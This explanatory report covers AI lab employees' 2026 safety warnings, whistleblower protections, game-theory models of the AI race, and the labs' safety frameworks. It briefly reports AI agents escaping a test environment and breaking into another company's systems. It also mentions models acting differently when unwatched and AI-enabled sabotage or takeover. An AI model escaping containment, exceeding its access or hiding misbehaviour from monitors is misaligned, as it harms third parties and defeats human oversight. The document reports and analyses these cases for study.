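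David Robinson gave an example from July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded to his essay by saying it was continuing to strengthen its safety measures. In an NPR interview, published as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), he repeated that the "culture is broken".

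Coxon and Robinson both thought that competition was making AI more dangerous. Coxon mainly described researchers' beliefs and predicted that companies would cut corners, whereas Robinson described a process he had taken part in for years. Robinson's essay is therefore better evidence of how commercial pressure affects safety work, while Coxon's posts are more useful for learning which catastrophe lab staff fear.

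Robinson's complaint resembles one that Jan Leike made in 2024, when he resigned as joint head of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left a month earlier, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of AGI remained. He did not think those who left had coordinated their departures, and described people "sort of individually giving up".

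### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

Lab employees have also issued public warnings without resigning. They published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon left. The statement asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world control how fast automated AI research advances. The signatories thought the world "may need the option to buy time" for security measures and oversight.

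The statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and people could support it without thinking that there was already an emergency. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" but were concerned about how the technology was advancing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

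One version of the statement lists 1,171 employees. Nolan reported more than 1,200 signatories the day after publication and more than 1,300 by September. They included Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google; and Leike, by then at Anthropic. Many signatories build models rather than study safety, so the list cannot show how many safety researchers supported the request. It also cannot show how many people read the statement and declined to sign.

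According to the statement, every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". An agreement would remove this pressure only if each company could check that the others were keeping to it. Experts quoted by Nolan therefore suggested something like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits that apply to everyone.

The personal comments went further than the joint text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that frequent releases would outpace efforts to deal with misuse and misalignment. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to slow down before the government became involved.

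Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, later told Reuters that the companies were "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem". He argued that people doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". If he is right, a statement about the need for collective action could also give a company an excuse to continue. The signatories could reply that a company acting alone might lose its influence without making the world safer.

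### What staff may say in public

Employees' contracts can limit what they say publicly. A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal company secrets, so a researcher could usually say that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, but not that an unreleased model failed a particular test. A non-disparagement agreement also forbids criticism of the company that reveals nothing secret.

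Many warnings are vague, partly because employees have often promised to keep secret the details that would let somebody check them. VandeHei and Allen complained that the September warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements with no end date. Those who refused risked losing vested shares, which they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI apologised, said it would not take back vested shares and released most former employees from the agreements. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

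In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what the signatories feared was legal.

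California has since addressed part of this problem with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the largest models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a serious danger. The law covers risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the million deaths used in some surveys. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

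The protection has three important limits:

- It covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- They must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act.
- They must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

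These rules probably would not have covered Coxon, who worked on pretraining, described a general danger and published his concerns on social media. Robinson's job was closer to what the law covers, but the law does not protect disclosures to a magazine either. The Act does much more for someone who takes evidence of a particular danger to an official than for a researcher who wants to warn the public.

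Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees in any industry who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. US securities law protects staff of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. If a listed AI company told investors that a model had passed a safety test when it had failed, an employee could report this as possible fraud. In the European Union, whistleblower protection was due to extend in August 2026 to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

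The limits of these protections became more important in October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not say what the information was or who had received it.

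The three denied this in an open letter on 8 October. They wrote that the company's statements about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reported. They also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

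Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information was shared. A company has good reasons to protect details that would help somebody steal a model or bypass its safeguards. But *A Right to Warn* called for staff to be able to take concerns to an independent organisation, and SB 53 does not protect such disclosures. Even if OpenAI acted fairly, a safety researcher who saw three colleagues lose their jobs might now hesitate to have an ordinary conversation with an outside expert.

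### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics think talk of extinction helps AI companies, because a product that could destroy humanity sounds powerful and investors may pay more for a share in it. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, pointed out that the latest warnings came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Others suspect the companies want regulation that would keep out smaller competitors. A safety test that cost $50 million would be a minor expense for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up.

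Coxon anticipated the first charge, writing "This is not a marketing stunt". He had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned equity in OpenAI and might have gained if Anthropic suffered, but this seems an unlikely motive because he accused OpenAI of understanding the danger even less.

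Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. He added that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asked whether they would really give up their equity once the company's share sale had made them rich. Nobody has offered Thomas that trade, so he gave up much less by making the statement than Coxon did by leaving.

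Some of what employees said would make poor advertising. A marketing department might want customers to hear that a model is extremely capable, but it would be unlikely to ask the head of alignment science to announce that the company has no plan for controlling the model's successors. Coxon also claimed that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. If so, their public statements understate their fears.

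Researchers expressed similar fears long before these share sales, which makes the timing a weaker argument than it first appears. In the 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, before ChatGPT existed, the median OpenAI respondent put the chance of a drastic loss from misaligned AI at 26%. The prospect of a share sale might make a company more willing to let its employees talk, but it cannot have caused the fears they already had.

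The suspicion about regulation is more plausible when applied to the companies. Amodei and other executives signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and large firms could probably shape any resulting rules and afford to comply with them. But warnings can also bring restrictions that hurt these firms. According to Nolan, US government actions in the two months before the statement led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its own. Coxon's temporary ban would stop smaller competitors from catching up, but it would also threaten the growth that investors in the leading labs were paying for.

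Researchers who sincerely believe their warnings can still be wrong. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and blamed it on the industry's culture. In a small community where everybody reads the same books and hears the same fears, a belief can seem well supported because so many colleagues share it. Coxon had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a well-known book about the dangers of advanced AI, while at school. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away.

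Benthall also objected that the warnings don't define the risk. Analysts often calculate risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. For a flood, the hazard is the chance of high water, the exposure is the value of the houses near the river, and the vulnerability is the share of that value the water would destroy. In the September warnings, the exposure is clearly everybody alive and perhaps everybody who might live later. But Benthall found "AI" too vague as a hazard, and wondered which outcomes Marks could have meant by "similarly bad" to extinction.

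This is a fair criticism of a few short posts. A government cannot use Hubinger's figure to decide whether to spend money on securing laboratories, inspecting data centres or preventing a coup. Coxon and Christiano did name particular dangers, self-improving AI and loss of control respectively. But they left out the steps between those events and everybody's death, and a reader who doubts any of those steps has little reason to accept the 10%.

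### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign in public are a self-selected group, so the number of public resignations doesn't show how many researchers are afraid. Imagine a lab with 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 think that AI is quite likely to kill everyone. If one in ten of those 100 resigns with an open letter, the public will see ten letters. It would also see ten letters if 900 researchers were afraid and one in 90 of them resigned this way. Researchers who leave because they are bored or think the dangers are exaggerated rarely make the news.

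The replies to Coxon have the same problem, since an employee who disagreed with him had little reason to say so to millions of strangers. Wang called his view "a common sentiment amongst my peers", and Marks said that concern rose with seniority, but neither gave figures. Their posts make it very hard to believe that Coxon was almost alone in his view. An anonymous survey of everyone at a lab would be a much better way to find out whether 10% or 70% of its researchers agreed with him.

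Many serving staff own shares in their employer, which gives them a reason to slant what they say, and those who think it is reckless are more likely to have left already. Hubinger's belief that Anthropic is trying its best is therefore unsurprising. His admission that the company has no plan deserves more weight, because it could embarrass Anthropic and reduce the value of any shares he holds.

Shares can also influence when people leave. Mills noted that others who resigned over safety had done so after years of work, presumably after their shares had vested. Suppose a researcher becomes worried in March but would lose $2 million by leaving before December. If she resigns in January with an open letter, readers may think something alarming has just happened at the company, when she has been worried for ten months.

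Staff can come under pressure even when no money or threats are involved. In the videos collected by Palisade Research, employees said labs celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, said its teams had become more isolated from each other before she left, and that it was getting harder to influence the direction of the technology. Employees who are ignored may leave or stop raising objections.

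Speaking out was also easier for Anthropic's staff, because their chief executive largely shared their view. The dismissals at OpenAI a month later, whatever their reason, may have made employees there more careful. If fewer OpenAI researchers speak publicly in 2027, they might be less worried about AI or more worried about their jobs, and the number of public warnings would not show which.

Testimony is most useful when it describes something the witness saw and others can check. Robinson's claim that OpenAI's launches left too little time for care is an example, because the company's records could confirm or refute it, whereas nobody can check Hubinger's 10% estimate in the same way.

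## Theoretical arguments about racing and about working inside a lab

Lab staff often say they keep going because a rival would build dangerous AI anyway. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, can show when this is a good reason. In some models, a lab gains by cutting safety whatever its rival does. In others, two labs race only because each expects the other to, and both would slow down if they trusted each other. A safety researcher deciding whether to work at a lab faces a similar problem, because someone less careful might take the job if they don't.

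### How competition reduces safety in a simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

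Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, a team gains little by taking risks because skill mostly decides the race, but when μ is small, a reckless team can easily overtake a more skilful one.

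Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. Suppose that n teams have all chosen the same s, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ.
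- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.

The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More enmity and more teams both raise this chance.

The table applies the paper's formulas with μ set to 1. The percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

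| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about skill levels. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, e. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster 80% of the time.

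This matters for any lab that hopes to get ahead first and become careful later. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the forum user CA23 (2026) thought that Anthropic planned to race to the most capable AI it could control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expected the lead to be less than a month.

More teams usually make things worse, but they can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

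The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes a single race with a single winner, no government intervention, no small accidents that frighten the teams into changing course, and equal hostility between all teams. Its most doubtful assumption is that precautions always slow a team down. Customers want reliable products, so some safety work helps a company compete. The model applies best to precautions that customers don't notice, such as spending another two months checking whether an AI system behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

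### Two labs choosing between careful and fast

This invented example shows the incentives for two racing labs. If a careful lab wins, its AI causes a catastrophe 2% of the time. If a fast lab wins, its AI does so 10% of the time. Labs that go at the same speed have equal chances of winning, but a fast lab beats a careful one 90% of the time. Each lab values its own safe win at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. The last two columns of the table differ only in how much Lab A values a safe win by Lab B.

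| Lab A | Lab B | Chance of catastrophe | Lab A's payoff if B's safe win is worth 40 | Lab A's payoff if B's safe win is worth 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 2% | 68.6 | 93.1 |
| Fast | Careful | 9.2% | 84.9 | 89.8 |
| Careful | Fast | 9.2% | 42.2 | 82.7 |
| Fast | Fast | 10% | 63.0 | 85.5 |

For example, when both labs are careful, Lab A wins safely 49% of the time, which contributes 49 points. Lab B also wins safely 49% of the time, which at 40 points per win adds 19.6, for a total of 68.6.

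If a rival's win is worth 40, Lab A does better by going fast whether Lab B is careful (84.9 instead of 68.6) or fast (63 instead of 42.2). The same is true for Lab B. So both go fast and get 63 each, when they would have got 68.6 each if both had been careful, and the chance of catastrophe is five times as high. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player has a best choice whatever the other does, but both end up worse off by making it. A promise to be careful wouldn't help unless somebody could enforce it, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

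If a rival's win is worth 90, going fast against a careful rival lowers Lab A's payoff from 93.1 to 89.8, so when both labs are careful, neither gains by speeding up. But when both are going fast, a lab that slows down alone lowers its payoff from 85.5 to 82.7. Lab A should therefore be careful if it thinks there is more than about a 46% chance that Lab B will be.

A lab that learns its rival is close behind may cut corners, but one that can see its rival testing models properly may feel safe doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues did not model information about rivals' safety testing, though they noted that secrecy could make it harder to build trust. Requiring labs to disclose their safety tests might therefore reduce the danger, even if requiring them to disclose their progress increased it.

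How much a lab values a rival's win depends partly on which catastrophe its leaders fear. Leaders who mainly fear misalignment may be content with any safe AI, whoever builds it. Those who fear that a rival would use AI to seize lasting power will value its success little, even if the rival's AI follows every instruction. They may then accept a higher risk of losing control of their own AI to stop the rival from seizing power.

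Good intentions can have the same effect. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) described leaving Anthropic after almost two years, partly out of doubt that the company's existence made the world better off. Zarkesh argued that employees who think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety.

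Those employees might still be right. Suppose Lab B will go fast whatever Lab A does, and is so careless that its AI would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time. If Lab A is careful, the overall chance of catastrophe is 27.2%. If Lab A goes fast, it wins more often and the overall chance falls to 20%. With the other numbers unchanged, racing reduces the danger whenever Lab B's risk is above 12%. But staff at each lab may believe the other is the careless one, and they can't both be right. If Lab B's risk is 10%, Lab A reduces the danger by being careful, though only from 10% to 9.2%.

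### Whether to start automated AI research when a rival might

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, November 2026) applies game theory to automated AI research. Conitzer, an academic AI researcher, had attended an event the month before where some people described the decision to start such research as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Others disagreed, including Geoffrey Irving, who had also told Reuters that companies were exaggerating the coordination problem.

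In Conitzer's game, two players each decide whether to start automated AI research. A player who starts gains 1 but causes expected damage of r to both players. At first, Conitzer assumes the damage adds up, so each player suffers 2r if both start. If neither starts, both get 0.

| Damage (r) | Payoff to each if both start | Payoff if only you start | Payoff if only the rival starts | Best choice |
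|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | Start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Start, though both lose |
| 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Don't start |

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears only when r is between 1/2 and 1. When r is above 1, a player who starts loses more than it gains, even if it cares about nobody else. On these assumptions, people who think the danger far outweighs the benefit can't justify starting as a reluctant response to a rival.

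Conitzer then assumed the opposite, that the second player to start adds no danger. This would be true if self-improving AI either always destroys humanity or never does, and nobody knows which. If r is 3/2, a player who starts alone gets −1/2 and would do better to wait. But once the rival has started, the player gets −1/2 by joining in and −3/2 by holding back. So whether both are waiting or both have started, neither has a reason to change course alone. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. The second version of the two-lab example, where a rival's win is worth 90, has the same structure.

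Making r larger doesn't remove the trap, because each player, however frightened, still does better by starting if it is sure that the other will. More alarming evidence about AI would therefore stop two labs like these only if it also gave each a reason to expect the other to stop.

Conitzer compares the players to neighbours who share a house that might be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the whole house could burn down, so the other might as well light some too. They could end up in this absurd position if they had burned tiny candles safely for years and the shops then began selling only very large ones. AI companies may likewise be racing towards self-improving AI out of a habit formed with weaker models. Conitzer thinks both the neighbours and the companies should be able to agree on the safer choice.

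Conitzer suggests that the truth probably lies between the two assumptions about damage. Two independent 10% chances of disaster combine to 19%, which is nearly their sum, while a single shared 10% chance stays at 10%. Labs that use similar training methods may share the same flaws, which makes their risks overlap. But a second lab could also have its own accident or have its model stolen. The "they'll do it anyway" argument for joining in is stronger if the labs would all fail for the same reasons.

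Both versions assume that the players agree about r. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who doubts that every company wants to slow down, would expect some rivals to behave as if r were 1/4 and start regardless. A lab that puts r at 3/2 should then start too if the dangers overlap completely, but hold back if they add up. Conitzer also leaves out any advantage from being first. In the older race model, that advantage makes teams cut safety.

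Nobody knows what r is. At the event, which FAR AI had organised, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. One member declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others suggested conditions ranging from better computer security to making sure an AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so much because people imagined different results. Some pictured a much stronger version of current AI, acting mostly through computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots, or AI that understands the world in ways humans can't follow. Better computer security would help a great deal in the first case and perhaps very little in the last. People who agree that automated research is the most urgent danger may therefore disagree about what would make it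 safe.

### What a safety researcher can do inside a lab

Even if a lab is wrong to race, a safety researcher might do some good by working there. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many safety researchers at AI companies think they must either stop and let less conscientious people take their place, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm.

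One reason to stay at a lab is that its researchers can study models outsiders have never seen, and can sometimes change how the company trains them. In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's models, a move he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. There he could help write the document that describes how a model should behave, rather than criticise it from outside. He showed the essay to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, but wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

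Safety researchers may also influence their colleagues. A commenter replying to Ellen on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argued that people in an organisation gradually adopt each other's beliefs, so if some keep making a good case that AI could kill everyone, the rest will take the danger more seriously. The commenter thought that even people who make models more capable could have this influence. Their warnings might be more persuasive because safety isn't their job, and they might know about projects that the safety team doesn't.

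A successful lab could also have influence outside the company. CA23 criticises Anthropic's strategy but accepts that commercial success is very useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Both benefits depend on the company staying near the front, so they are also arguments for racing.

The most common argument for taking a lab job is that somebody worse would otherwise fill it. Suppose that a skilled researcher would find eight of the ten serious flaws in a new model, while her replacement would find six. Hiring her means two more flaws are found, which may still matter a lot if one of them would let a criminal design a virus. But the comparison should also include what she would do elsewhere. If she could help an external evaluator find three flaws that nobody else would notice, she would do more good there.

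By the same reasoning, she is less responsible for harm. If her reputation helps the company look careful, her replacement's would probably help almost as much. People who say that an individual's departure would change little should therefore be cautious about claiming that her presence makes a large difference.

### How safety work can help a lab compete

At least two years before the resignations of 2026, Remmelt Ellen argued that safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic do more harm than good. Part of the argument is that methods for inspecting models and making them follow instructions also help engineers build better products. For example, a technique that stops a model from inventing drug doses makes the model safer, but also lets the company sell it to hospitals. Ellen added that research into dangerous abilities could inspire colleagues to build new ones.

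A representative of 80,000 Hours disagreed in the replies, saying that working at a lab could be the best step for some readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. Ellen quoted the organisation's advice that much of the work that makes models more useful probably doesn't make them more dangerous, and she asked what this claim was based on. Whether it is true probably depends on which danger is meant. A model that follows instructions better is less likely to pursue aims of its own, but it would be more useful to somebody trying to seize power. Researchers who fear misalignment and researchers who fear power concentration could reasonably disagree about whether the same project helps.

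Ellen also thought that a visible commitment to safety helps labs recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers. There is some evidence that it helps with recruitment. When Jan Leike and others left OpenAI in 2024, Fortune (2024) described Anthropic, which had presented itself as more concerned with safety, as the main beneficiary. A company can therefore also lose staff by neglecting safety, which gives safety researchers some power over their employers.

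Working inside a lab can also affect a researcher's judgement. Ellen warned that it is hard to think clearly about safety while working long hours among people who are all paid by the same company. Zarkesh's experience fits this. After leaving Anthropic, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, and was surprised by how much they changed Zarkesh's views. But Zarkesh had doubts before leaving, and people outside the labs can influence each other too.

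Lab employees told Gladstone AI's interviewers that they would probably lose their influence at work if they went public. But if a safety lead stays quiet to keep her influence, people could take her silence to mean that the experts have things under control. Her choice should depend on whether she has any influence, and if she can't name a decision she has changed, she has little of it to lose by speaking.

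The commenter who defended lab jobs accepted that labs would use safety staff to improve their image, but thought that one person's refusal to take a job would do little to prevent this. Someone else had asked Ellen why it would be worse for people from the effective altruism movement to fill these jobs than for others to. Ellen answered that treating this only as an individual decision can be limiting. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs, a whole community might start to see the work differently. If a hundred people resigned instead of one, a company might not find enough qualified applicants to replace them.

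### Bengio's appeal to leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. He addressed his letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work.

Bengio admitted that he had made the same mistake he feared they were making. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he did not want to believe that his life's work could do harm. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out. He was a university professor when he played down the warnings, so attachment to the work can be enough to make someone reason this way, even without a lab salary.

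He accepted that there were real reasons to stay, especially the information and resources that lab staff have. But he thought that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected two common arguments for racing: that the United States must automate AI research before China does, and that each company must do so before its less moral rivals. He thought that no country or company was ready to build such AI safely, and that governments were unlikely to regulate it in time.

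In terms of the two-lab example, Bengio was denying that one lab is at 10% and the other at 30%. If every lab is at 30%, a safety-minded researcher has little reason to care which one wins. But his argument is a reason to leave only if the researcher can do more good elsewhere. A safety team that fails to slow the race can still prevent some accidents that might happen if its members left.

Bengio's alternative was LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design and does not scheme against people. He wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to it that month. Researchers therefore have somewhere else to go, which weakens the argument that only the labs have the resources for serious work. Bengio also has a reason to encourage resignations, since he told readers that LawZero needed people like them. LawZero's safer AI may also come too late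 if it takes five years to build and the labs automate their research in two.

Benton, who had already left Anthropic for the evaluator METR, was pessimistic that governments would restrain AI development while only the companies could see how fast it was advancing. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Benton thought independent evaluators could reveal this and change the companies' incentives. Benton also thought that even holding progress at its current pace might be a success, but pointed out that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could face action under antitrust law, which forbids some agreements between competitors.

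### A pledge to stop work together

Individual researchers could try to coordinate without waiting for their companies. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post on an online forum, proposes a conditional pledge. Each researcher would promise to stop making AI more capable for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier lab made the same promise. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research.

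The pledge would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Organisers would check that each signatory worked at one of these companies but keep the names secret unless enough people signed. Meanwhile, a website would show how many had signed at each company, without naming the companies. The idea came partly from biologists who agreed to stop work on "mirror life" (artificial organisms made from mirror-image versions of natural molecules) because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

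This arrangement suits a Stag Hunt, because nobody has to stop until enough others have agreed to. It would be less stable in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a lab whose staff broke their promise would gain the most. It is also hard to choose N. If it were 50, a lab with 1,000 researchers could carry on with the other 950, but if it were 500, the pledge might never take effect.

Even a failed pledge could be informative. A public count of people willing to risk their jobs would be stronger evidence of concern than signatures on an open letter. The proposal suggests that if hardly anyone signed, governments would have a reason to stop relying on the industry to regulate itself. But a low count could also mean that few researchers thought a pause was necessary, or that they didn't trust the website to keep their names secret. The proposal notes that there is probably no risk-free way to verify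 a work email address.

Some researchers would risk much more than others by signing the pledge. A wealthy researcher with American citizenship could afford several months without pay. A researcher on an H-1B work visa who lost her job would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Staff at Chinese labs might also face more government scrutiny. Leaving out Chinese staff would make the pledge easier to organise, but Western researchers might then refuse to sign for fear of helping Chinese companies catch up.

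One commenter doubted that a walkout would slow progress much if progress depends more on computing power than on people, and estimated that less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind the leaders. A year-long pause would therefore need support from staff at companies such as xAI. The proposal's author replied that labs still needed their researchers, but agreed that time might be running out for a walkout to have a major effect. A company would lose less from a walkout as AI systems do more of the research themselves.

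## Company safety rules and what companies did when risks appeared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published rules about what they will do if their models become dangerous. In 2026 OpenAI decided that one of its models had reached the highest danger level in its rules, which let outsiders compare the company's promises with its decisions.

Anthropic had already dropped its promise to stop development if safeguards fell behind, and gave competition as the reason. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems, then released a more capable model within two months of the attack. OpenAI didn't mention rivals in its announcements about the pause, so the effect of commercial pressure is harder to judge.

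### Which dangers the rules cover

The rules mostly work through capability thresholds. A company tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as guiding a science graduate through making a known virus, and has to add safeguards if the model can. The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose thresholds OpenAI was still applying in September 2026.

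| Danger | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Two thresholds |
| Misalignment | One threshold, for AI with enough access and ability to carry out serious sabotage | No threshold, but some rules on safeguards |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | Two thresholds |
| Persuasion | No threshold | No threshold since April 2025 |
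| Power concentration | No threshold, but a possible result of automated research | No threshold |

The companies' policies also cover different levels of harm. Anthropic's focuses on the worst outcomes, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's includes anything that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that killed 5,000 hospital patients would meet OpenAI's definition but probably not Anthropic's. This difference may be one reason Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks.

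Google DeepMind's equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the company has expanded it to cover manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models. Its framework is therefore the only one of the three that treats manipulation as a separate danger.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. It now tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and often need solutions from society as a whole. It deals with them through other policies, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning.

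OpenAI's definition measures harm in deaths, injuries and dollars. If a government used chatbots to talk voters into abolishing elections, nobody might die and the economy might grow, so the definition would exclude the event. The Delphi researchers, by contrast, counted a worldwide collapse of democracy as a catastrophe. OpenAI's definition could also explain why it has no category for power concentration, though the company gives no reason for leaving it out.

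Anthropic comes closer to addressing this risk. It fears that automated research in fields such as weapons, robotics and AI could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". It also recommends that labs with such AI restrict what their own staff can do with it, "up to and including the company’s CEO". This is a recommendation for the whole industry, while Anthropic's own plan is to keep logs of all critical AI development and search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. None of its thresholds would apply to a government that bought obedient AI and used it to stay in power.

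These gaps don't match what experts fear, so a framework is a poor guide to which dangers a lab's researchers fear most. When the Delphi panel chose their top concerns, power centralization and disinformation came second and third, just behind weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic and OpenAI have no threshold for either. One reason may be that a company can test whether a model helps design a virus, but can't easily test whether it would help end a democracy. The reason may also be commercial, because a filter for questions about viruses affects few customers, while a rule against power concentration might stop a company from selling to a large customer or limit the company's own power.

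### What makes a company act

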